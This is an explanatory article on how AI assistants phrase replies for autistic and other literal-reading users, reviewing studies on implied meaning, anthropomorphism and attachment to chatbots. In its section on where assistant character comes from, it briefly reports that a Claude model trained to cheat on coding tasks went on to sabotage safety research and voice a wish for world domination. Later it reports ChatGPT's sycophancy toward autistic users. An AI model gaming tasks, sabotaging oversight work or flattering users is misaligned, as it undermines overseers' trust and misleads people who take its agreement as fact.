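# How an AI assistant should speak and behave with autistic and other users who take its words literally and grow attached to it

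## What is an assistant's character, and which users does the question concern?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and holds conversations in everyday language. Its character, which developers also call its persona, consists of its stable habits of tone, self-description, agreement and refusal. These habits affect all users, but they may have different effects on autistic people and on others who take words literally or have become attached to the assistant. Developers have to decide whether the assistant should speak differently to these users and, if so, which habits should change.

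Suppose a user writes that nobody has called all week, and the assistant replies, "I'm always here for you." Many readers would take this as a kind phrase, but a user who takes it literally will hear a promise that the assistant cannot keep. The service can go down, the user can hit a usage limit, and the company can replace the model with one that talks differently. A user who has also come to depend on the assistant for comfort will be hurt as well as misled when this happens.

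### Where the character comes from

An assistant is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a character can emerge from prediction alone. To continue a novel or a forum argument accurately, the model has to reproduce the people in it, including their moods and manners. Developers can then make a rudimentary chatbot by giving the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. Friends often write "I'm always here for you" to each other, so it is not surprising when a model that learned from their text produces the phrase.

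Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training. They reinforce the replies they prefer, such as knowledgeable and helpful ones, and suppress useless or harmful ones. On this theory, post-training refines the Assistant character without changing its basic nature. One piece of evidence is that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the trainers explicitly asked for the cheating, Claude no longer expressed that desire, presumably because cheating on request is not a sign of bad character. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure how complete it is and whether it will hold as post-training grows.

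If the theory is right, developers cannot adjust one habit without affecting others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does not serve the person. Such a rule could teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. A special rule for lonely or autistic users might also affect the model's character more broadly.

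*Claude's Constitution* is another layer of the character. It describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy", for example, may want several. This approach suits most people, but a user who says exactly what they mean, and wanted one word, gets an answer based on a guess about what they meant. Literalness can therefore cause trouble when the assistant interprets the user, as well as when the user interprets the assistant.

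OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which developers and users can. Among the defaults, tone and style may shift with the flow of a conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. Both companies present these documents as aims and concede that their models do not always meet them.

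The assistant's behaviour also depends on the operator, the business that builds a product on top of the model. Operators write instructions that users often cannot see. They can give the assistant a different persona, restrict its topics, and stop users from changing certain behaviours. Askell and colleagues give "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an example of an instruction that Claude should simply follow. A distressed user of such a product may get a refusal and never learn why.

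Finally, users can choose a style themselves. ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The differences are large enough to matter to a literal reader. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wonders whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence," while the Quirky reply describes the user's brain spinning a tiny silence "into a whole Greek chorus".

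OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls that raise or lower warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use. None of them changes how the assistant uses figurative language or talks about itself. To change those, a user has to write a custom instruction, which OpenAI says applies to new conversations until the user changes or removes it. Stored memories can also affect the assistant's character. For example, a saved preference for serious replies can tone down a playful personality.

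The training and written guidelines are the same for everyone who uses a given model, and the operator's instructions usually vary by product. The assistant's character varies from person to person mainly through settings, custom instructions, memory and whatever the user says in the conversation. A developer who wants to serve literal readers can therefore change the default for everybody or leave each person to ask for a change. But someone who took a phrase as a promise may not know there was another way to take it, and so may not know to ask.

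### Autism, neurodivergence and the range of language ability

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from behaviour. The DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, first listed it as a separate category in 1980 and stressed language deficits and unusual speech, such as echoing other people's words. The current edition merges communication and social interaction into one domain. It requires persistent difficulties with social give-and-take, nonverbal communication and relationships, along with restricted or repetitive behaviour, and people who speak fluently can meet these criteria.

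ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) is a persistent pattern of inattention, or of hyperactivity and impulsiveness, that begins in childhood and interferes with daily life. Intellectual disability, which also begins in childhood, means marked limits in reasoning and learning as well as in everyday practical skills. A person can have more than one of these diagnoses. "Neurodivergent" is a broader social term, not a diagnosis, for people whose minds work differently from most people's. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* warns against treating neurodivergent people as one group, because they differ in how much stimulation and interpersonal feedback they need. A terse, low-key assistant that suits one autistic user might lose the attention of someone with ADHD.

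Autistic adults also vary widely in language. The best figures come from studies that follow people from early childhood. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies. In two such groups, 35% and 46% of the adults took the version of a standard autism assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. As few as 25% scored average or above for everyday communication. Even among adults with enough language to answer questions about themselves, 46% screened positive for developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language itself. Yet on structured tasks such as vocabulary tests, autistic adults do as well as or better than comparable non-autistic adults.

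These long-term studies probably overstate language difficulty among autistic adults as a whole, because they cover people diagnosed as children and leave out those whose autism went unnoticed until adulthood. Most other autism research has the opposite bias, since it excludes people with significant cognitive disability. This bias is stronger in chatbot research, which mostly covers people who type fluently. The findings of that research may not apply well to a minimally speaking adult who communicates through a picture board or a speech-generating device.

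Literal reading, attachment and an autism diagnosis overlap only in part. De Marchena and colleagues quote an autistic adult who had memorised so many idioms that they could "instantly translate them". Someone who is not autistic but is reading in a second language may have trouble with the same idioms. A widower with no diagnosis can become deeply attached to a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is. Literal reading and attachment also need different remedies. Rewording "I'm always here for you" corrects a false belief, but it does nothing for a person who understood the phrase and would still grieve if the assistant changed.

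English-speaking autistic adults generally prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism". Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, follows other autistic self-advocates in using "autistic person", and *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* cites a study in which 87% of autistic adults preferred identity-first wording. But Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, found that 68.3% of the 1,026 Dutch autistic adults they surveyed chose the person-first form. "Autistic person" is the better general choice in English, but that is not a good reason to correct somebody who describes themselves differently.

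### Double empathy, attachment, anthropomorphism and sycophancy

The double empathy problem is Milton's name for the idea that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual. He argued that it arises in the interaction between two people with different outlooks, not simply because autistic people lack a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. Autistic people deal with this misunderstanding constantly, while non-autistic people find it unusual.

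The evidence for this popular idea is inconsistent. In an early experiment, 72 people passed a story along chains, and details disappeared fastest in the chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 adults at three sites and found no difference between mixed and matched chains. *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) had 143 adults build towers in groups of four, and the all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than the mixed groups did. In the 2025 chain experiment, however, the non-autistic chains reported higher rapport.

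The theory is also disputed. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that researchers have defined the concept poorly and confuse it with several others; *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* is a published reply. For an assistant the theory works only as an analogy, because a chatbot is not a second person with a social world of its own. The analogy still supports the modest design principle that when a user takes a stock phrase as a promise, the developer should examine the phrase before blaming the user.

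Attachment is an emotional bond, and psychologists recognise it by four markers:

- seeking closeness to the other party,
- distress at separation or loss,
- turning to the other party for comfort under stress (a "safe haven"),
- drawing enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life (a "secure base").

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users of AI companions, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, show all four. According to *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of his May 2026 working paper, part of the evidence is a study of only 14 users of the companion app Replika. In another study, Replika users rated their relationship with the companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Findings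 about companions may therefore overstate how attached people become to ChatGPT or Claude. De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind, which can arise when the chatbot responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update, and he does not treat attachment as harmful in itself.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It happens in the user's mind, but the assistant's words can prompt it. For example, Anthropic recounts that Claude once promised the company's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropomorphism and attachment can occur separately. People become attached to objects they never mistake for people, and a user may believe that a chatbot has feelings without caring much about it.

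Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied posts by autistic ChatGPT users and found complaints about this, particularly around self-diagnosis. One user had talked ChatGPT into calling itself "autism-adjacent". The researchers worry that a person who reads literally may take an agreeable reply for a statement of fact.

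### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would be a randomised trial that assigns autistic and non-autistic adults to assistants that run on the same model and differ only in character, then lets them talk for weeks or months. Researchers would measure literal reading and attachment separately from diagnosis. At the end, they would check what each person believed the assistant could do for them, how heavily they relied on it and how they were doing.

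Such a trial would need both autistic and non-autistic users. If a plain-spoken character helped both groups equally, it should become the default for everyone. Only a difference in how much it helped each group (an "interaction", in statistical terms) would justify speaking to them differently.

No trial of this kind has been found among computing preprints, though medical databases and trial registries may hold one. The nearest design is *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment that compared a friendly chatbot with a direct, task-focused one on a navigation task. The friendly version left users more satisfied and was associated with higher task success. However, a third group, which received step-by-step instructions and no chatbot, did best, so the experiment doesn't establish that warmth is the better default. It found no significant evidence that gender changed the effect of style. It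 reports no such comparison for autism or literal reading, and a navigation task gives users little opportunity to become attached.

*NeuroWise* (2026) does involve autism, but it trains neurotypical (non-autistic) people to communicate better with autistic people. Thirty neurotypical adults practised talking to "Alex", a simulated autistic partner. In the scenario, they had disrupted Alex's Friday pizza night by bringing home Thai food. Some participants could see Alex's stress level and received automated coaching. No autistic person used the system in the study.

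*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier studies in which autistic people preferred less human-like robots and chatbots, while human-likeness may increase satisfaction among other users. The trial would look for this kind of group difference, but people can prefer a manner of speaking that serves them badly. Ma and colleagues studied 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr in which users describe both benefits and problems. The posts can't show how common either is, because the writers identified themselves as autistic and chose to post, and nobody assigned them to one character or another.

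## Do autistic people take words more literally, and how should an assistant phrase things?

Many autistic people say that they take words literally, and clinicians have reported the same since Leo Kanner's work on autism in 1943. Laboratory results are less clear. Autistic adults who speak fluently miss implied meanings a little more often than other adults, but in several experiments autistic participants differed mainly by being slower or less sure. The gap also depends on general language ability and on how researchers ask the question. A diagnosis is therefore a poor predictor of whether a user will misread a given sentence, so developers will usually do better to fix the sentences that are easy to misread.

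### How large the difference is

*Stage 2 registered report* (Wilson and Bishop, 2022) describes two rounds of a test of implied meaning. In one item, a person asks, "Did you hear what the police said?" and another replies, "There were lots of trains going past." The participant has to say whether the second person heard the police. The correct answer is no, which the reply implies but doesn't state.

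In the first round, 66 autistic and 118 non-autistic adults could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". After adjusting for vocabulary and grammar, the researchers found that autistic participants were about 2.6 times as likely to give the wrong answer and 6.2 times as likely to choose "don't know". But when the researchers removed the "don't know" option, autistic participants usually gave the right answer to the questions they had avoided.

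For the second round, the researchers published their methods and predictions in advance. They tested 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults, who now chose between "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" and "no". Out of 40 implied meanings, the autistic group got 35.8 right on average and the non-autistic group 37.3. The autistic group also gave fewer firm answers (18.7 against 22.8). Both gaps were modest, a little under half a standard deviation, and the groups did equally well on a grammar test. A few autistic participants made many more mistakes than their group's average. Most of the autistic group had a degree or were studying for one, so the result may not hold for people with learning disabilities.

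The missing "don't know" option may explain why the gap shrank. Chat is more like the first round, because a user who isn't sure what the assistant meant can choose not to act on it, and the confusion will go unnoticed.

Autistic adults can also take longer to reach the same meaning. *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (O'Shea, Cersosimo and Engelhardt, 2024) reports an eye-tracking study of 18 autistic and 22 non-autistic students who listened to new metaphors such as "the cup with the ears". The students chose between pictures of a cup with handles, a cup without handles, and a cup next to a boy pointing at his ears. Both groups picked the right cup about equally often, but the autistic students took about 0.8 seconds longer on a metaphor, after adjusting for each group's speed on literal phrases. They also looked longer at both the right picture and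 the picture with the boy, which matched the literal meaning. The researchers interpreted this as difficulty setting the literal meaning aside. A delay like this can make someone lose track of a spoken conversation. It matters less in chat, where people read at their own pace, though a long reply full of new metaphors would still be tiring.

The experiment closest to chat used written stories. Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024), in *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker’s intention*, gave 26 autistic and 26 neurotypical students short scenes that ended in a possible hint. In one, a friend in your car says, "I'm cold." If the friend knows that the heater is broken, this is only a comment; otherwise it is probably a request to turn the heater on. When the speaker didn't know about the problem, autistic students chose the request 86.5% of the time and neurotypical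 students 82.7%. When the speaker did know, autistic students chose the comment 85.6% of the time and neurotypical students 89.4%. The groups did not differ reliably, although an experiment this small could miss a subtle effect. The stories also supplied the context that readers needed, and an assistant's reply may not.

Autistic people seem to have less trouble with familiar requests than is often assumed. The studies that Frost and colleagues review show that autistic children and adults generally recognise questions like "Can you open the window?" as requests. *NeuroBridge* (2025), on a tool that helps neurotypical people understand autistic communication, gives the example of someone who answers that question with "Yes". In one of the studies in Frost and colleagues' review, autistic participants made the opposite mistake and heard a request even where the context called for a literal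 answer.

Differences in language ability explain much of the disagreement between studies. O’Shea and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses in which autistic people were less accurate than non-autistic people with metaphors or other figurative language, by 0.63 and 0.76 standard deviations. In one of these, verbal ability accounted for about 60% of the variation between studies, and the gap shrank or disappeared among people with strong verbal skills.

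Two studies of younger people support the same conclusion. *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues, 2021) tested 28 autistic and 31 other young people in Norway, aged roughly 10 to 16, on 24 metaphors and 24 literal sentences that used the same words. The autistic group scored lower on both kinds, but its drop in score from literal sentences to metaphors was about the same as the other group's (six items against five). *Making beds and dying of boredom literally* (Ponciano, Vicente and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 autistic children with 124 others, matched on verbal age, using everyday Spanish phrases like "make the bed". The groups were equally accurate at choosing pictures, but the autistic children were slower and varied widely. The children never saw pictures of the literal and non-literal meanings side by side, so any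 who preferred the literal meaning could not show it.

Group differences tend to be largest when people have to explain a metaphor in their own words, and smallest when they pick from a list of meanings. Chat users have no such list, so multiple-choice results may underestimate how hard an assistant's reply is to understand.

### Why some readers take words literally

Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for chat. If the cause is core language skill (vocabulary and grammar), an autistic user with a large vocabulary should need no special treatment. Users with weaker language should struggle whether or not they are autistic, and common words and short sentences should help them. This fits the Norwegian results, but it can't be the full explanation, because the adults in Wilson and Bishop's second round differed on implied meaning but not on grammar. Vicente,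 Michel and Petrolini (2023), in *Literalism in Autistic People*, add that children with developmental language disorder also find figurative language hard but do not show the same bias towards the literal reading.

The older explanation is that autistic people have difficulty working out what others think and intend. If so, they should have trouble with irony, teasing and jokes, where the reader has to recognise the writer's attitude, and much less trouble with idioms, which can be learned by heart. Ponciano and colleagues note that many studies find special difficulty with irony and sarcasm, and several find none with indirect requests. But Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, gave 191 adults a range of communication tests, expecting to find an isolated mind-reading difficulty in the autistic group, and instead found broader differences in how people process information when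 they judge what someone means. Vicente and colleagues also object that most people understand a metaphor without first considering its literal meaning and then reasoning about the speaker's mind. The mind-reading explanation therefore assumes that the literal meaning is already unusually strong for autistic people, which is what it is supposed to explain.

Vicente and colleagues' own proposal starts from the idea that readers constantly predict what a writer is going to say and mean. They suggest that autistic people are less certain of these predictions and settle the doubt by choosing the safest reading, which is usually the literal one. Being less certain is different from disliking uncertainty. A traveller who dislikes uncertainty may worry about missing a flight even though she thinks she will probably catch it, while a traveller who is less certain thinks she is less likely to catch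 it.

On this account, the riskiest sentences in chat are those with two sensible readings and nothing to show which is meant. "You might want to call them" would cause more trouble than "it's raining cats and dogs", and simpler words wouldn't help. The "don't know" answers in Wilson and Bishop's first round fit this account well. The second round fits less well, because Wilson and Bishop had predicted that confidence would fall much further than accuracy, and it didn't. The account is theoretical, and Vicente and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

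Relevance theory holds that listeners look for the interpretation that tells them the most for the least effort, given what they assume both sides know. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021), in *Mutual (Mis)understanding*, argue that different things stand out to autistic and non-autistic people, so each side can wrongly assume that the other shares its starting point. They recorded eight autistic adults, each in three conversations of about ten minutes: one with someone they knew, one with a non-autistic stranger and one with an autistic stranger. Mutual understanding was unexpectedly high in every pairing, and conversation flowed best between autistic partners. Eight people are too few to establish how common misunderstanding is, but the study is evidence against the idea that it is constant. For chat, the theory implies that the assistant and the user will each misread the other, and should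 do so less often as they spell out more of the context.

The evidence doesn't single out one of these explanations, and different people may read literally for different reasons. A developer doesn't have to choose between them, because stating what the reader would otherwise have to infer helps whether the trouble is with the writer's attitude, competing meanings or missing context. Plain vocabulary helps readers whose difficulty is with language itself.

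### Which sentences to change, and how

Non-autistic adults also missed about three of the 40 implied meanings in Wilson and Bishop's second round, so explicit wording should be the default for everyone. An assistant can still use figures of speech, unless someone who took them word for word would do the wrong thing or believe something false. A metaphor that is fine in a pirate story may need replacing in instructions for taking medicine.

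Softened advice is a particular risk. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, interviewed 11 family carers and support professionals of workers who were autistic or had intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). One interviewee said feedback could sound like "a nice-to-have" when the worker's job depended on it. An assistant that writes "you might want to" creates the same problem. Another interviewee described the "blank stare" that follows an instruction to "just make a pizza", because the worker doesn't know the steps and is afraid of getting them wrong. These accounts come from carers and professionals, not from the workers themselves.

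The sentences in this table are invented examples of the main types.

| Type | The assistant writes | Word-for-word reading | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "Let's put a pin in the visa question." | Unclear; possibly that the question is settled | We will come back to it later |
| Indirect advice | "You might want to call your doctor about that rash." | A guess about what the user may feel like doing | Call the doctor |
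| Polite offer | "Feel free to paste the whole contract." | Permission, which the user can ignore | The answer depends on the rest of the contract |
| Vague hedge | "That should be fine with most medicines." | It is fine with mine | I don't know about yours |
| Joke | "Sure, email your boss at 3 a.m. Bosses love that." | A recommendation | Wait until morning |
| Role-play | "You're hired! You start on Monday." | A real job offer | A line in a practice interview |

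The idiom only needs swapping for its plain meaning. The other five need more work, because the reader also has to know how sure the assistant is and what to do next. They could read as follows:

- Indirect advice: "Please call your doctor about the rash today. I can't tell from a description what is causing it, and they can examine it. If your face swells or you have trouble breathing, call emergency services straight away."
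- Polite offer: "I need to see the rest of the contract to answer this, because the notice period may be in a part you haven't pasted. You can remove any names first. If you'd rather not share it, I can still explain the part I have."
- Vague hedge: "Please check with a pharmacist before you take the first tablet. I don't know whether this is safe with your medicine, because I don't know which one you take. If you tell me the name, I can help you write down what to ask."
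- Joke: "I'd wait until morning to send this. The second paragraph sounds angry to me, though I'm only guessing at how your boss would take it. Save it as a draft and read it again after breakfast."
- Role-play: "That's the end of the practice interview. I was playing the manager, so this isn't a real job offer. We can practise the salary question next, or stop here."

Nobody has tested these wordings on autistic readers. They are longer than the originals, which makes them harder to read for someone who is tired or overwhelmed, so each one opens with its main point. They needn't sound cold, because giving a reason and leaving the person a choice are both friendly. The joke could stay if it came after the advice and the advice made sense without it.

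An assistant should also say exactly what it is unsure about. A user who reads "I don't know which one you take" knows where the doubt lies and how to resolve it, but one who reads "should be fine" has to work out how worried to be. Leaving out any mention of uncertainty would be worse, since a literal reader would then take a guess as a fact.

Clear wording doesn't help if the statement is false. If an assistant claimed to have feelings, exaggerated its praise or promised to be there forever, plainer wording would mislead a literal reader more.

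### Tools that explain tone and hidden meaning

Assistants can also help people interpret what others write. Some autistic users in Ma and colleagues' study paste confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant, and ask it to soften their own blunt drafts.

Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, built a prototype texting app using GPT-4. One feature, Interpret, describes the tone and meaning of an incoming message and explains any sarcasm, figurative phrases or emojis in it. Preview predicts how the recipient may feel about the user's draft, and Suggest offers a softer version if the draft seems blunt. Eight autistic adults, recruited at a university, tried the app in a session of about two hours. They first planned a birthday surprise with a scripted character called Ben, then a trip with a version of Ben played by GPT-4, which deliberately used jokes, sarcasm and emojis.

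Seven of the eight participants wanted all three features in their everyday chat apps. When asked how much they would like to keep each feature, they rated Interpret 6.25 out of 7 on average, Preview 5.88 and Suggest 5.13. Participants liked that Interpret underlined ambiguous phrases only when they hovered over a message, and one said seeing too many underlined at once would make them anxious. Some wanted safeguards against relying on the app too much.

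These ratings show that people liked the app, but the study did not measure whether they understood messages better. Participants gave Interpret 6.5 out of 7 for getting the tone and meaning right, but in the second conversation GPT-4 was explaining messages that GPT-4 had written. Messages from a real friend or manager would be a harder test because the model can't see the history they share with the user.

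The carers in Curry and colleagues' study then used a chatbot to help them design tools for workplace incidents they had described. Their ideas included discreet reminders that a conversation with a customer had gone on too long, software that turns unclear feedback into concrete steps, and devices that use bodily signals to warn of stress. For every kind of ambiguity in the study, from unwritten social rules to requests for support, at least one carer proposed the reminders and at least two proposed the feedback software. Curry and colleagues did not test any of these ideas with workers, and they warn that a device that makes the workplace clearer to workers could also let employers watch them more closely. One participant worried that helpers who "jump in too fast" leave the person no chance to work something out alone.

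This suggests that a general assistant should explain a phrase when the user asks, rather than annotate everything. It should also present its reading of someone else's message as a guess and offer a way to check it with the sender. For instance, it could write, "I think your manager wants the report today, but 'when you get a chance' could also mean this week. You could ask, 'Do you need it by five?'"

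### Is plain wording patronising?

Many autistic people are good at metaphor and enjoy it. *Shutdowns Are Like You’re Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* analyses the metaphors autistic adults use for shutdowns, including the one in its title. It also cites two studies in which autistic children and adults invented more creative metaphors than people of the same age and language level. An assistant that stripped the imagery from its replies to these users would treat them as less able than they are.

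Language models may be prone to this mistake. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), ChatGPT simulated autistic and non-autistic people working together. It regularly indicated that the non-autistic characters should communicate in a clear, structured way, and it portrayed autistic people's needs as likely to disrupt the work. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), researchers showed 11 autistic adults examples of AI advice. Many liked that the advice for autistic users was more specific, but one said some replies seemed to "imply the person is broken".

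Another objection is that avoiding figurative language takes away the chance to learn it. Skogli-Christensen, Lefstad and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, and say teachers and parents should explain figurative language instead. They reviewed seven studies that taught it to autistic learners aged 5 to 18: five on metaphor, one on idioms and one on sarcasm. Learners improved on the phrases they practised. Those who studied metaphor or sarcasm often managed new examples too, but those who studied idioms showed little improvement on new ones. The studies were small, and an adult who asks about a tax form hasn't asked for a language lesson. Still, the review supports keeping an idiom and adding its meaning when a user wants to learn.

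These objections apply to simplified language and to guessing from a diagnosis, but not to saying clearly what the user should do. The autistic adults in Wilson and Bishop's 2020 study had larger vocabularies than the non-autistic ones, so there is no reason to give such readers easier words. A direct request like "Please call your doctor today" isn't condescending, even to a novelist. And if a user describes their exhaustion as a blue screen, the assistant can use the same metaphor and still make its advice explicit.

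Only the user knows whether they enjoy jokes and idioms, so the assistant can ask once, for example, "Do you like figures of speech, or do you prefer plain wording?" The user can then save the answer as a custom instruction. But users can't report a misreading they haven't noticed, so the assistant should be explicit from the start when it gives advice about health, money or deadlines.

The assistant should also ask when it is unsure what the user meant. If someone requests "a word that means happy", it can give one and ask whether they would like more. De Marchena and colleagues report that autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm mutual understanding, and that non-autistic people tend to mistake this for rudeness.

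## Do autistic people become attached to chatbots more readily than others?

Autistic people may become attached to chatbots more readily than others, but the difference looks small. In a survey of ChatGPT users, people with more autistic traits reported slightly more affection for it, but those traits accounted for only about 3% of the variation between users. The survey included no question about diagnosis. Interview studies that have included autistic people are too small or too selective to show how common attachment is. There is better evidence for a related tendency among autistic adults, who are somewhat more likely than other adults to feel that objects have feelings. This could make them quicker to bond with a chatbot, though a person can have either experience without the other.

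### Giving feelings to objects

On online forums, autistic people describe feeling sorry for paperwork shut in a filing cabinet, or for a single crisp left in its bag. White and Remington (2018) surveyed 87 autistic and 263 non-autistic adults about this in *Object personification in autism*. They kept the survey out of online groups devoted to the subject, because posting it there would have inflated the figures. Of those who answered the questions about objects, 56% of the autistic adults and 33% of the others said they saw objects as having feelings or other human-like traits.

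Autistic and non-autistic adults remembered similar amounts of this from childhood. Autistic adults scored 0.45 standard deviations higher for the present, so they may be less likely to grow out of it. However, participants reported their own diagnoses, and the topic may have attracted volunteers who recognised themselves in it.

*Autistic traits and loneliness in autism are associated with increased tendencies to anthropomorphise* (Caruana, White and Remington, 2021) found a similar pattern in a larger survey, which combined data from 870 people in Britain and Australia, 281 of whom had an autism diagnosis. People with more autistic traits anthropomorphised more, with a correlation of .278 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link is less certain among people without a diagnosis. In that group, the correlation was .197 for the whole questionnaire but close to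 zero for each of its two halves (childhood and adulthood). These figures are hard to reconcile, because the total is the sum of the halves.

A more basic problem is that the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in people with many autistic traits as in people with few. *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* (Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports this from a study of 492 adults from the general population. One item asks whether you ever feel that your computer or printer is "being deliberately awkward". Many people say this as a figure of speech, so someone who takes it literally may be answering a different question. The researchers did not test that explanation, but they shortened the questionnaire to nine items that worked better across both groups.

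With the original version, autistic traits explained only 1–2% of the variation in anthropomorphism after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With the shorter version, the link was weaker, and it appeared when they used the full range of trait scores but not when they divided people into high and low scorers.

### Why autistic adults might do this more

Some researchers had expected the opposite result, reasoning that if people use theory of mind to imagine what an object feels, those who find it hard to work out what others think should do so less. The review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* describes studies on both sides. Clutterbuck and colleagues suggest reconciling the findings by separating how often someone attributes feelings from how accurately they do it. A person might readily feel that a pen is sad and still struggle to tell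 when a friend is. *Imagining Others’ Minds*, a paper on children's role play, adds that White and Remington never measured how well their participants understood emotions, so it is not known whether the people who felt sorry for objects were the same people who had trouble doing so.

Loneliness is another possible cause. In a follow-up with 90 autistic adults, Caruana and colleagues found that those who anthropomorphised more as adults also tended to be lonelier (a correlation of .242). Those who did it weekly or daily scored about half a standard deviation higher on loneliness than those who rarely or never did. The researchers suggest that autistic people want company as much as anyone but get fewer chances to find it, partly because non-autistic people are less inclined to approach them. However, a survey at a single point in time can't show that loneliness came first.

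Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, tested whether a need for company explains the link between autistic traits and anthropomorphism in 685 adults and 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14. They concluded that it could not fully account for the link in adults. Adolescents with more autistic traits didn't anthropomorphise more than their classmates, and after adjustment for social connectedness, they recalled doing it less than their classmates did when they were younger. The habit may develop later in people with more autistic traits and so last longer, or the results may again reflect a flaw in the questionnaire.

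These bonds can both comfort and distress people. Caruana and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which autistic and non-autistic adults said that objects gave them a sense of safety and friendship when they lacked close human relationships. They could also become upset when an object got damaged, much as they might over a sick friend. Some of the forum posts White and Remington read were despairing, and several writers asked for help with what they saw as a problem.

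It isn't clear how far these findings apply to chatbots. A filing cabinet gives no sign of having feelings, so a person has to imagine them, whereas a chatbot can write "I'm so glad you're back." Such wording might affect autistic users more strongly, because they already tend to anthropomorphise. Or it might narrow the difference between autistic and other users, because it prompts everyone to anthropomorphise.

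### Autistic traits and affection for ChatGPT

*Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* (Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, 2025) directly tested whether autistic traits are linked to attachment to chatbots. The study surveyed 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Participants completed a 50-item questionnaire on autistic traits and a short one on social anxiety, took a test of reading emotions, and responded to 12 statements about ChatGPT, such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT".

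Autistic traits and attachment had a correlation of .176, which means that about 3% of the variation in attachment goes with variation in autistic traits (.176 squared is about .031). The rest has to do with other differences between people or with measurement error. On average, people who scored six points (one standard deviation) higher on autistic traits scored about two points higher on an attachment scale that runs from 12 to 84.

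Most participants weren't very attached. The average score was 21.73, or less than 2 per statement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A typical user with many autistic traits would therefore still deny feeling much for ChatGPT.

The researchers then tested whether emotion recognition or social anxiety might connect autistic traits to attachment. In the emotion test, participants saw 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the feeling that best matched each one. People with more autistic traits did somewhat worse (a standardised effect of −.29), and people who did worse reported more attachment (−.18). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about .052, a little under a third of the overall association. Social anxiety rose sharply with autistic traits, but anxious people were no more attached to ChatGPT than others, so it did not provide a similar link.

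Suriano and colleagues suggest that chatting to a program is easier for people who find others hard to read, because there are no faces or tones of voice to work out. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study measured everything at once, so it can't show what caused what, and researchers disagree about whether the eyes test measures the ability to read emotions. Suriano and colleagues also required a p-value below .003, to allow for the number of tests, but the indirect effect had a p-value of .006.

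The sample has weaknesses too. The researchers sent the survey to their own WhatsApp contacts, asked them to pass it on, and then posted it on social media. More than two-thirds of the participants were students. The researchers didn't ask whether participants had an autism diagnosis, and the average autistic trait score was 20.7, well below the usual clinical cut-off of 29. The result describes differences among mostly non-autistic young adults, and the pattern among diagnosed autistic people could be stronger, weaker or absent.

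The attachment scale is another problem, because it comes from research on brand loyalty. The researchers took statements about a product and replaced the product with "ChatGPT". The scale covers affection, connection and passion, which someone might also feel for a favourite pair of trainers. It has no items on whether people turn to ChatGPT for comfort or would be distressed to lose it, which a measure of attachment should include.

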